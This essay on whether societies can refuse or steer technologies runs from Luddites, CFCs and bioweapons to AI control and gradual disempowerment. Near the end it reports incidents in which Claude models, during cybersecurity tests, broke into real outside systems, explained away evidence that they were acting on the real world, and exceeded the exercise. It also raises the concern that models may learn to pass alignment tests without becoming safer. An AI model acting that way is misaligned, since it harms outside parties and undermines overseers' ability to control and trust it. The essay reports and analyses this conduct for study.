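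On the forum LessWrong, *Human agency at stake* summarises a reply by Ilija Lichkovski, who argues that the order of inventions could be largely fixed while history still depends on a few people and moments with enormous influence. A standard example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. His decision is very good evidence that the use of a technology can depend on one person, but it doesn't show that anyone could have prevented the missiles from being built.

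A self-described technodeterminist makes a different complaint in *Water Above the Ocean*: the Mechanize essay argues at length that technology determines how societies turn out, but spends only a paragraph and a half on whether a highly automated world would be good. This gap matters for the advice to hasten automation, because even if something harmful is certain to arrive, there is still a reason to want it later.

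### Machine breakers

People who think AI is unstoppable often compare sceptics to the hand weavers who resisted mechanical looms in the early 19th century, according to Discover's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* The Luddites, who broke machines in that period, mostly lost, but not all of them wanted to keep machines out.

From 1811 to about 1816, textile workers in the English Midlands and North smashed machines at night and sent employers threatening letters signed with the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. Knitters in Nottinghamshire had used stocking frames for two centuries, and they mainly attacked frames whose owners cut pay, hired untrained workers or made shoddy stockings. Their fight was therefore over how people used the machine. Some employers raised pay for a while.

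The croppers of Yorkshire, who trimmed woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, wanted to stop the spread of machines that threatened their work. A law of 1551 banned one of these machines, and the croppers asked Parliament to enforce it. Parliament repealed the law in 1809. In 1812 it made frame-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties. The authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. According to figures quoted by the historian E. P. Thompson, the number of mechanical shears in Yorkshire rose from 100 in 1806 to 1,462 in 1817, by which time about a third of the county's 3,378 croppers had no work.

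Farm workers did better in 1830, when they destroyed threshing machines across southern England. The government hanged 19 people and shipped almost 500 to Australia, but farmers were slow to bring the machines back. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged this the most effective machine-breaking of the century. Winter labour was cheap, so a threshing machine saved a farmer little, and local ratepayers had to support the workers it replaced. By contrast, a cloth manufacturer who gave up mechanical shears would have lost business to a neighbour who kept them.

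### Guns in Japan

Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese smiths were making them in large numbers. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868, licensed the gunsmiths and ordered fewer guns. The American writer Noel Perrin made the story famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) as a case of a country returning to the sword. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists the episode as a 250-year ban.

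Historians of Japan seriously doubt this version. David Howell and others have shown that farmers kept guns throughout the period to hunt or scare off boar and deer, and in some places villagers had more guns than the samurai. Lords kept guns in their armouries and maintained schools of gunnery. The shoguns exercised real control over the use of guns by restricting who could own one and for what purpose, but they never abolished guns.

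Japan did stop improving its guns. It had no major war between 1638 and the 1860s, and it kept most foreigners out, so a lord with old guns faced no better-armed enemy. The disadvantage became clear in 1853, when American warships arrived with far better weapons and demanded that Japan open its ports. Within 15 years, Japanese armies were fighting each other with imported rifles.

### Biological weapons

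In November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, which had run since 1943. The advisers who supported the decision thought such weapons were too slow and unpredictable to be much use to a country with nuclear weapons. They also worried that American research would show poorer states how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans development and stockpiling, took effect in 1975. Nearly all states have since joined, but the convention has no system of inspections.

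The Soviet Union was among the first to sign the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. At about the same time, it set up a network of nominally civilian institutes called Biopreparat, and its secret weapons programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. The United States has gone without biological weapons for more than 50 years with little military disadvantage, but the treaty did not stop the Soviet programme, which was the largest in history.

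### Chemicals that destroy ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, non-toxic chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most spray cans containing CFCs in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production. They soon agreed to phase out CFCs completely, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 elsewhere.

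Every state in the world has joined the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to phase out CFCs and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join, and richer members paid poorer ones to switch to alternatives. Production of the chemicals the treaty covers has fallen by about 99%, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040.

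DuPont made roughly a quarter of the world's CFCs. It fought regulation and, around 1980, nearly stopped looking for alternatives. It resumed the search in 1986, when limits looked likely, and came to support a phase-out. So the substitutes came partly from the pressure to regulate. Many of them are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those too.

Compliance is also easy to check, because CFCs stay in the air for decades. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal factories, and emissions fell again.

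The withdrawal of CFCs is the best example of nearly all of humanity controlling a technology. It meets all four tests, including the last, because people had relied on CFCs for half a century before withdrawing them.

### Cloning and supersonic flight

In 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult. Dozens of countries then banned the cloning of human babies, and the UN General Assembly condemned it in a non-binding declaration in 2005. The United States never passed a federal ban. Nearly 30 years later, nobody has credibly shown that a cloned human exists.

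The ban on human cloning seems remarkably successful, but it is hard to say how much restraint it took. The scientists who cloned Dolly the sheep began with 277 reconstructed eggs and got one living lamb, and many cloned animals have died young. Infertile couples can use ordinary fertility treatment. Few people want a clone badly enough to accept such risks, so there has been little temptation to break the ban. Gene editing, a neighbouring field, shows how fragile a scientific norm can be. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited, a procedure that Chinese rules prohibited. A court sent him to prison for three years.

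Supersonic airliners tempted governments more. In 1964 American officials had aircraft break the sound barrier over Oklahoma City several times a day for six months. By the end, about a quarter of the residents said they could never learn to live with the booms. Congress stopped paying for Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, after spending close to $1 billion, and in 1973 the aviation regulator banned civilian supersonic flight over land.

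Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, which entered service in 1976. Only 14 flew for airlines, and the last retired in 2003. Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as an ordinary jet, so it would probably have struggled even without the overland ban. The opponents of the Boeing aircraft may have saved taxpayers from a bad investment. The ban's main drawback was that some business travellers arrived a few hours later. It had lasted more than 50 years when President Donald Trump ordered the regulator in June 2025 to repeal it.

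### Communities that decide together

The Amish are a Christian group of roughly 400,000 people, mostly in the United States. They live in church districts of about 20 to 40 families, and each district has its own unwritten rules, the *Ordnung*, which members reaffirm before communion twice a year. When a new device appears, members ask how it would affect family and community life, and they often let a few people try it first.

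In the early 1900s, some Amish families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, had telephones at home. Church leaders banned these in about 1910 because they thought people would gossip on them and visit each other less. Later, many districts allowed shared telephones in small sheds, so members could call a doctor or a supplier but would not chat all evening. Members may also ride in a hired car but not own one.

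This is the clearest example of a group that adopted something, changed its mind and got rid of it. The Amish can also better foresee a device's effects, because they can watch what it has done to their neighbours. But the control belongs to the community. Members who disagree can leave, but those who do so after baptism face shunning by family and friends. Amish children usually finish school at about 14, which makes it harder to live elsewhere.

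The Amish can accept slower farms and workshops partly because a larger society defends them and they can use its hospitals and drivers. Even so, they have had difficulty keeping smartphones out. Amish builders want smartphones to talk to customers, and a phone is easy to hide in a pocket.

### Refusals in computing

In 1965 a committee of social scientists led by the economist Richard Ruggles proposed that the US government combine the data its agencies held on separate computer tapes in a National Data Center. Researchers wanted the center for statistics on subjects such as poverty. In 1966 Representative Cornelius Gallagher held hearings at which witnesses warned that it could come to hold a file on every citizen. By 1968 the government had given up the plan.

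Congress went further with the Privacy Act of 1974, passed soon after the Watergate scandal. Federal agencies had to announce what files they kept on people, let people see and correct their own, and in most cases get consent before sharing them. But an agency could share a file without consent for a "routine use", and it largely decided for itself what was routine. In 1977 the welfare department compared its lists of recipients with the federal payroll to find people who were claiming money wrongly. The Act didn't apply to credit bureaus, which built their own files on most adults.

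The opponents of the National Data Center thus blocked the center but not what they feared it would do, because agencies with computers could compare files without putting them in one building. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to break down "information silos" and share more data. Unions and advocacy groups sued in response, and the 1974 Act gave them one of their grounds.

Schools have had more success in keeping phones out of the classroom. France banned them for pupils up to about 15 in 2018, and by the end of 2025 more than half of American states restricted them by law. A school can see whether pupils obey, and because the rule applies to everyone, no child misses a conversation the others are having. But even when pupils obey, the bans haven't always brought the benefits people hoped for. A 2025 study by Victoria Goodyear and colleagues compared about 1,200 pupils at 30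 English schools. Those at stricter schools used their phones about 40 minutes less during the school day, but their total daily use and mental well-being were no different. In the same year, David Figlio and Umut Özek found that suspensions rose in the first year of a ban in a large Florida district, and that the ban raised test scores by about one percentile in the second.

An age limit for social media also has to work in children's homes. Australia's ban for under-16s carries fines of up to A$49.5 million for platforms but no penalty for children. Within weeks of its start, platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, yet after half a year nearly all 14- and 15-year-olds were ignoring the ban. Closing teenagers' accounts evidently doesn't keep them away if they can easily open new ones. Compliance may still improve with stricter age checks or a new generation of 13-year-olds.

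### Conditions that help

In the refusals that lasted, the technology had few producers and a substitute, people could see or readily imagine the harm, others could check who was complying, and those who refused lost little to those who didn't. The ratings below are rough.

| Case | Few producers | Visible harm | Substitute | Easy to check | Little competitive loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
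| CFCs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost complete |
| Supersonic flight over land | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Lasted over 50 years |
| Cloned babies | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Yes | No known case |
| Biological weapons | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Disputed | United States stopped, Soviet Union cheated |
| Mechanical shears | No | To croppers | Yes | Yes | No | Failed |
| Social media under 16 | Yes | Disputed | Partly | No | No | Mostly failed so far |

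The Soviet biological weapons programme is a useful test because it met several of these conditions. Only states could run such a programme on that scale, and the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons as an alternative. But it could cheat with little chance of discovery, and some of its officials believed that the Americans were cheating too. Soviet planners thought they had something to gain by continuing, whereas Nixon's advisers had seen little to lose by stopping. The competitive loss from stopping therefore depends on what each side believes about the other, and mistaken beliefs are hard to correct without inspections.

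The croppers' defeat suggests that visible harm and easy checking don't help much if the people harmed have no power to enforce a refusal. Everyone in Yorkshire knew which mills had mechanical shears, but Parliament sided with the owners.

Nuclear weapons, the case that Mechanize considers decisive, lie in between. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Verfassungsblog estimates that about 31 to 38 states considered or started a programme, and most of these gave up. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Enriching uranium takes large plants that inspectors can find, and many of the states that gave up had an ally whose bombs protected them, which was a partial substitute for having their own. States have therefore had considerable control over which of them got the most powerful weapon available, but they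 have not got rid of it, so Mechanize has been right so far on that narrower point.

Verfassungsblog adds three conditions that apply early in development: the project is long and uncertain with nothing to sell along the way, a single institution controls it, and the public is averse to it. Maas finds these conditions absent or weaker in AI.

A refusal can also reinforce itself. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by the research organisation AI Impacts, describes how this happened with nuclear power. Until about 1970, reactors got cheaper as companies built more of them. Regulation and protests then raised costs, tenfold in the United States. Companies built fewer reactors, so they learned less about how to build them cheaply and safely. Many countries now find reactors too expensive to be worth a political fight. Refusing nuclear power may be a poor use of control, because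 some countries that gave it up burned more coal instead, and air pollution from coal kills people every year.

### Which cases get onto the lists

These conditions come from a handful of cases, most chosen because they are famous. Longer lists exist, but they have a similar weakness. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects situations in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back out of concern for others. By October 2023, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* listed three such cases that researchers had investigated (nuclear power, geoengineering and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine) and 11 plausible ones they hadn't.

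Successful cases can show that restraint is possible, but not how often it works or why. Suppose people have tried to refuse 200 technologies and succeeded with 20. A researcher who studies only the successes finds that 16 of the 20 had a good substitute and concludes that substitutes help. But if 144 of the 180 failures also had a good substitute, the share is 80% in both groups, and substitutes made no difference.

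In some of the successes, nobody may have had a strong incentive to use the technology also, which AI Impacts regards as the biggest reason to doubt its own cases. Deliberately infecting volunteers might have made covid vaccines available more than a month earlier and saved many thousands of lives, but most of that benefit would have gone to the public, and it is unclear how much Pfizer or Moderna would have earned from it. Regulators had little incentive either, since people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for delaying something useful.

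Maas, by contrast, thinks people underestimate how often technologies are abandoned. They remember the weapons that states built and forget those that were never built, such as the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. They may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, but says many still need much more analysis.

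Many of Maas's cases in Verfassungsblog would fail the tests of control even if the history is right. For centuries, people in England didn't build mechanical sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them, so no one chose the delay. Maas attributes the decline of the electric car after 1900 partly to a feeling that petrol cars were more masculine. But batteries of the time held little energy for their weight, so most drivers who wanted to tour the countryside would have picked petrol anyway.

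Both biases are probably real, and nobody knows which is larger. A better method would be to list everything that a government or an industry seriously considered in a given year, before anyone knew the outcome, and then keep following each item, because a refusal can end. For decades climate scientists avoided research on geoengineering, which would cool the planet by means such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. In 2005 this would have counted as a successful refusal. But in 2006 the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers on the subject had risen more than twentyfold.

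## Whether humanity can lose a control it never had

People worry about both how AI systems will behave and how far they will spread, and "controlling AI" can refer to either. Campaigners against CFCs did not worry about whether refrigerators would obey their owners.

### Two meanings of "controlling AI"

Control over AI can mean control over a particular system or over the course of the technology. The people who run a system control it if they can get it to do what they intend, notice when it does something else, and correct it or switch it off. Researchers call a system *aligned* if it reliably does what its developers or users intend. Control over the course of AI would mean that someone decides how far it spreads, in what form and for what use.

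People can have either kind of control without the other. Suppose every hardware shop lets an AI system do its ordering, and each system does what its owner asks. The systems bargain with the wholesalers' systems, and prices change every few seconds. An owner who would rather order by telephone can't, because the wholesalers no longer have anyone to answer it. All the owners control their own systems, but nobody chose the new way of trading and no owner can leave it. Conversely, a government might limit advanced AI to three licensed laboratories and enforce the limit, while the laboratories still couldn't predict what their systems would do.

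The two kinds of control are connected, though. If nobody could switch off a widely used system, nobody could withdraw the technology either. But a reliable off switch doesn't ensure that a firm or a state can bear the consequences of using it.

### Garfinkel's argument

People who warned about AI used to describe mainly a sudden disaster in which machines wipe out humanity. Many now speak more abstractly of humanity losing control of its future. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, questioned this phrase in a short post on an online forum. The argument runs roughly as follows:

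1. Over the past ten thousand years, farming replaced hunting and gathering, and complex states, slavery, epidemics and stricter hierarchies followed. No one decided that any of this should happen.
2. The modern industrial world came about in much the same way, and the people who lived through the change hardly understood it.
3. As long as competition is strong, or societies drift a good deal at random, no generation really gets to choose the future.
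4. Competition and drift are still strong.
5. So humanity doesn't control its future now, and it is unclear what losing that control would mean.

The first two premises fit the history well, including the spread of farming through Europe. Garfinkel qualifies the third, since a group such as the early Christians can occasionally have a lasting influence. But the conclusion seems too strong. Humanity has never chosen the general kind of society it lives in, but it did agree to stop making CFCs. If AI made such agreements impossible, people would lose an ability they have had, even if they have rarely used it.

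Garfinkel doesn't conclude that there is nothing to worry about, and offers three more precise versions of the worry:

1. Even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives and the world around them.
2. Future people might be unusually dissatisfied with the world they live in.
3. Humanity might have a rare opportunity to take control of its future, by coordinating closely and then making some decisions permanent, and might miss it.

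Garfinkel illustrates the worry about personal influence with the film *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in a simulated world. Those people may have almost as much control over the distant future as hunter-gatherers did twenty thousand years ago, but they have much less control over their own lives. The worry about dissatisfaction isn't really about control, because people can like or dislike a world whether or not they chose it.

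All three could come true even if AI systems did roughly what their users wanted. Garfinkel compares a missed opportunity to the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put nuclear technology under an international authority. The plan failed because the United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other, and the bomb's design had little to do with it. Garfinkel therefore thinks that people who believed aligned AI would be nearly enough to give humanity control of its future should give somewhat less weight to alignment research and somewhat more to work on coordination, but doesn't see this as a reason to dismiss alignment research.

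### A chance of control

Another participant in the discussion suggested that AI could destroy humanity's *potential* to control its future, which people can lose without ever having used it. Suppose there is a 1% chance in any century that states will agree on a lasting way to make decisions about the future together. Over 100 centuries, the chance that they do so at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If AI ended people's ability to reach such an agreement after the first century, the chance would be only 1%. People in that first century would probably not have had control, but humanity would still have lost most of its chance of getting it.

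This reply answers Garfinkel's puzzle about the phrase. But the 1% figure is invented, and if competition between states makes a lasting agreement impossible, humanity has no potential for control to lose.

A third participant made a stronger claim, that AI will take control one way or the other, so shaping the transition is humanity's first and last chance to have any control. The participant accepted that this must be less likely than the claim that AI is one opportunity among several. But it would matter so much more if true that people might do best to act as if it were.

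That is a risky way to reason, because anyone can make a claim more important by making it more extreme. People have been wrong about last chances before. Bernard Baruch presented his plan to the United Nations as "a choice between the quick and the dead". The plan failed, but 22 years later states agreed on a treaty that has helped keep the number of nuclear powers low. Anyone defending the claim about AI would have to explain why a failure this time would rule out partial agreements later.

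Garfinkel adds that missing the opportunity would be bad only if the generation that took it would have chosen a better future than the one that came about without it. A world government that made its decisions permanent in 1850 would probably have made women's legal subordination permanent. Permanent decisions also fail the fourth test of control, the ability to revise a choice. A generation that locked in its choices would have more control than any earlier generation but would leave less for later ones.

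### Hanson on value drift

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that AI is a special threat to the future. His book *The Age of Em* describes a world run by computer copies of human brains, and Garfinkel calls the book the most serious attempt to describe a possible future in detail. Most people today would dislike much of that world, although its inhabitants descend from human minds.

*Value drift* is gradual change in what people, or whoever succeeds them, care about. Hanson expects machines to outcompete people for jobs but doesn't see why this should make value drift much worse. Culture has already led people to hold an enormous range of values, with no obvious limits, and genetic engineering could widen the range. In the shorter run, AI systems will take over roles that people have held, or similar ones. AI may speed up change, but in Hanson's view people who fear value drift have no particular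 reason to focus on AI.

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) makes a similar point against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a book that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In Hanson's paraphrase, their argument starts from the claim that knowing how evolution or training shaped a mind is little help in predicting what it will want in new circumstances. Hanson objects that this would count against almost any large change in our descendants, human or not. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he also says that AI isn't likely to destroy much more value than other future scenarios would.

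Garfinkel answers that human biology at least strongly biases people towards certain values. Nearly everyone in every known culture dislikes pain and wants company, and most parents care about their children. An AI system need not share any of these biases, so it is natural for anyone worried that future agents will have very different and bad values to focus on AI. This seems right, although today's AI systems learn largely from human writing and pick up many human habits from it. It is uncertain how far this leads them to share human values.

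*Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* raises a simpler objection. Even if we can't ensure that our descendants will share our values, that is no reason to accept a risk that AI will kill everyone in the next decade. Hanson's argument assumes that AI systems start out fairly human and become strange only slowly, but according to the piece, current systems are a long way from that.

Garfinkel and Hanson agree more than this exchange suggests, because Garfinkel doesn't think changing values have driven history either. People did not take up farming because they had become less egalitarian or more favourable to slavery. Their values did change, but largely because technology and the economy changed. Garfinkel guesses that if technology and the economy had stood still, the average society of 1000 AD would have differed less than half as much from that of 10,000 BC. One participant pointed out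 that vegetarianism has been far more common in India than in southern China for centuries, despite a similar climate and similar crops. Garfinkel accepted this as a good example of a lasting difference that technology doesn't explain.

Garfinkel also separates how bad an outcome is from how much freedom people had to choose it. AI could lead to a much worse world by our standards than farming did by the standards of hunter-gatherers, but this wouldn't show that we had less freedom to choose the outcome than they had.

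### Institutions that need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed argument that people do have some control to lose. The hypothesis of gradual disempowerment is that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI replaces their participation, without any AI revolt.

Kulveit and colleagues see two reasons why today's institutions give people much of what they want. People direct institutions explicitly, for instance by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Institutions also need people, so they have had some reason to look after people even when nobody forced them to. The second influence is easy to overlook because no one has ever seen a society without it.

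A government needs taxpayers to fund it, soldiers to defend it, workers to keep the economy going, and a population that mostly obeys the law without constant policing. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security forces. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence helped make states more responsive. A state that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

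In the economy, shops sell coffee to ordinary people because ordinary people have money, and most of them have it because they can do useful work. Culture has also depended on people, because ideas need people to spread them. An idea that ruined everybody who believed it would tend to die out with them.

This influence could shrink without any change in the law. Suppose a government raises 100 billion a year, 80 billion of it from taxes on wages and on what workers buy. If a quarter of the workers emigrate, it loses 20 billion, or 20% of its revenue, so it has a strong reason to keep them content. Thirty years later, AI does most of the work and revenue has doubled to 200 billion, but only 8 billion comes from workers. If a quarter of them leave now, the government loses 2 billion, or 1%. Workers have the same right to vote as before, but the government has much less reason to keep them content.

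Kulveit and colleagues expect several pressures to push institutions in this direction. Firms that insist on human oversight would lose business to firms that don't. A company can copy an AI system in minutes, whereas training a person takes years. Employers pay payroll taxes and minimum wages for people but not for software. And people may stop learning skills they expect AI to take over. If few students train as translators because they expect machines to translate, there will soon be few translators, and most people who need a translation will have to rely on machines.

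The losses could also reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people could use some of the money to influence laws and public opinion, which would make it easier to replace more people. On a much smaller scale, some Claude users already let it decide who is right in a quarrel with a partner.

In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might be richer than ever but have less and less say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they would struggle to get food or energy because AI systems could outbid them for land and power. Aligning each system with its developers' intentions would not be enough to prevent either outcome. Kulveit and colleagues add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

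### Why the office computer was different

Office computers weakened some groups of workers but left people in general about as necessary as before. Cabot Bank needed the judgement of the exceptions clerks it kept, and Britain's newspaper printers could hold out for years because the papers couldn't appear without them. Even Murdoch's plant at Wapping needed staff, and the company recruited members of the electricians' union to run it. Gradual disempowerment would require workplaces that needed hardly anyone.

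Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could take over that work too. Their argument depends on AI becoming better or cheaper than people at nearly everything, including jobs that don't exist yet. AI can't yet do most physical work, so much of the process they describe is still a forecast.

States funded by oil offer a partial test, because they can tax their citizens little. Political scientists have found that dictatorships with large oil revenues have been less likely to become democracies since the 1970s, though they dispute how much of this is due to the oil. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and has remained one. This suggests that elections and courts can survive when a state comes to depend less on its citizens for money, if those institutions are already strong.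 But Norway still needs its citizens to work as soldiers, teachers and police officers, and a highly automated state might not need its citizens for those jobs.

### What the critics say

In an online discussion of the hypothesis, one critic objected that disempowerment means losing control people have now, yet supporters of the hypothesis rarely say what that control is. On an extreme definition, humanity has control if anything it unanimously chose would happen. The critic thought that humanity lacks control even on much weaker definitions. Power was in few hands long before AI. If most citizens of a liberal democracy wanted a company to shut down a data centre and stop running an AI model, they could not rely on getting their way, and even a large majority could not do it quickly, because laws and procedures protect the company.

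Another participant replied that large majorities can get such things if they care enough, since their representatives can pass a law. When majorities fail, the participant argued, it is usually because some people have more power than others, which is different from people as a whole losing power to machines. The critic answered that the imbalance could quickly come to favour AI systems, and that most people would have lost control in either case.

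The critic is right that a claim about loss needs a starting point. How much institutions depend on people's cooperation may be a more usable one than what the majority wants. One could ask how much a government or an employer would lose if a tenth of its people refused to cooperate, and whether that amount is falling. Economists could estimate this for taxes and some industries, but it would be much harder to do for culture.

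Another critic questions the assumption that institutions serve people fairly well today, citing a 2014 study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They analysed 1,779 policy questions in the United States from 1981 to 2002 and found that average citizens generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. Average and wealthy citizens often wanted the same things, so average citizens still got their way fairly often. If the study is right, American voters had less explicit control to lose than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. But it might also mean that people depend more on being needed, and would suffer more if they no longer were.

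Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios remain technologically deterministic. They include feedback that makes matters worse but none that holds the process back, and society slides towards catastrophe with hardly any organised opposition. Jedlička finds this implausible because disruptive technologies have often provoked revolts. People who depend on AI companies for income might form one political bloc, and people who have lost work or autonomy another. Serious conflict could break out before AI could replace most people, simply because they expected it to. Jedlička calls such a break a *social singularity*.

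Jedlička also objects that these scenarios assume AI will spread in much the same way everywhere. The European Union has stricter rules and stronger social insurance than the United States, and the Chinese government controls companies and public debate more tightly. Societies might therefore diverge, with some handling the change much better than others.

These are good reasons to doubt a smooth and uniform decline, but they are weaker objections to the mechanism itself. Workers can resist most effectively while employers still need them. In 2023 American screenwriters won limits on studios' use of AI after a strike of nearly five months, which hurt the studios because they had no other source of scripts. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, such strikes will get weaker as AI improves, so resistance would have to come early. Jedlička's prediction that people will react to what they expect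 gives a reason to think they might act in time. Differences between countries would also have to survive economic and military competition, and Dafoe's theory gives reason to doubt that they would. Finally, a revolt can change the course of a technology without giving anyone control over it, since the result may be something that neither side wanted.

### Systems that act

AI also differs from the office computer in that it can carry out long tasks on its own. A payroll computer in 1958 could print the wrong wages, but it did not choose suppliers or look for a way around an obstacle. In Arthur's model and in the history of the personal computer, people made all the choices that added up to an unwanted outcome. If AI systems pick suppliers, screen job applicants and recommend investments, people will no longer make all of those choices, and the course of the technology will depend partly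 on how well people control the individual systems.

Some evidence about this kind of control comes from four incidents, assessed by Anthropic in September 2026, in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but they did because the test environment was misconfigured. Anthropic found two recurring problems. The models tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real, and they were willing to take harmful actions to complete the task. In the most serious case, making the evidence clearer hardly changed the model's behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous.

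The incidents were not an attempt to take power. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide what they had done, and some models tried to stop. In every test, the models had been asked to carry out some kind of attack and ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's public products. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, two newer models took harmful actions substantially less often than the original one, but still at rates Anthropic found concerning.

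On the four tests, Anthropic did badly at foresight, because its checks before release had not shown that the models might behave this badly. Its choice to keep the exercises inside a simulation did not take effect. It did better at revision, since it could change its training, monitoring and test environments afterwards. But it did not identify one of the incidents, from January 2026, until August, and could not correct the behaviour it had missed in the meantime.

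Such behaviour also occurred in a separate exercise, in which the UK's AI Security Institute had given a Claude model internet access deliberately rather than by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that estimate. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited.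 They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR had access to much more private data for a later review of a different risk, that AI might speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

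If the risk is low mainly because the models can't yet do enough damage, it could rise as they improve, even if they become no less obedient. The increase would also be hard to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment tests, but a model may have learned in training to do well on them without becoming any safer.

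## Whether the course of AI can be steered

If the risk from AI systems is low mainly because they can't yet do enough damage, keeping it low requires some influence over how capable the systems become, who gets them, or how people use them. Compared with the office computer, AI is much easier to control at some stages and harder at others.

### Where control is easier and where it is harder

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Training one may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). A few factories make nearly all of the best chips, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. The desktop computer had no such bottleneck, since each one needed only a single cheap processor.

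A trained model can run on just a few chips, and most users need only a phone. So it is much easier to limit who builds advanced AI than to limit who uses it.

| Stage | Office computer | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Small firms could build one from cheap parts | Few firms have the chips and data centres |
| Adoption | Managers could buy one without approval | Employees can open a free account |
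| Form | IBM couldn't change the standard once others had copied it | A developer can change a hosted model for all its users at once |
| Use | Visible on a desk, but not to the manufacturer | Hard for employers to see, but the company running the model can block requests |
| Withdrawal | Nobody could recall the machines already sold | A developer can switch off a hosted model, but not a downloaded one |

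At the last three stages, control depends largely on whether the model is hosted, meaning it runs on the developer's own servers. Some companies instead publish a model's *weights*, the numbers set during training. Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and run it, and the developer has no more say over it than IBM had over a PC in somebody's office.

The American government used this difference in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided it had similar capabilities. This is good evidence that a state can withdraw a new model, at least briefly. No government could have done that to the IBM PC in 1985. But the suspension covered only one company's best models, and customers could use others in the meantime,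 so it fell far short of withdrawing all AI of that kind.

People who depend on a hosted model have less control than the owner of an old desktop computer had. A spreadsheet program from 1985 kept working whatever its maker later decided.

### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley that has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. *The Closing Window*, from August 2026, is about the narrower question of whether major governments could still restrain AI development if they later concluded that continuing it was too dangerous.

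Barnett starts from a plan for steering the course of AI. States would ban training runs that used more than a set amount of computing power. They would move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict research that made the limit easier to get around, and inspect one another. People could go on using existing models, so they would give up less.

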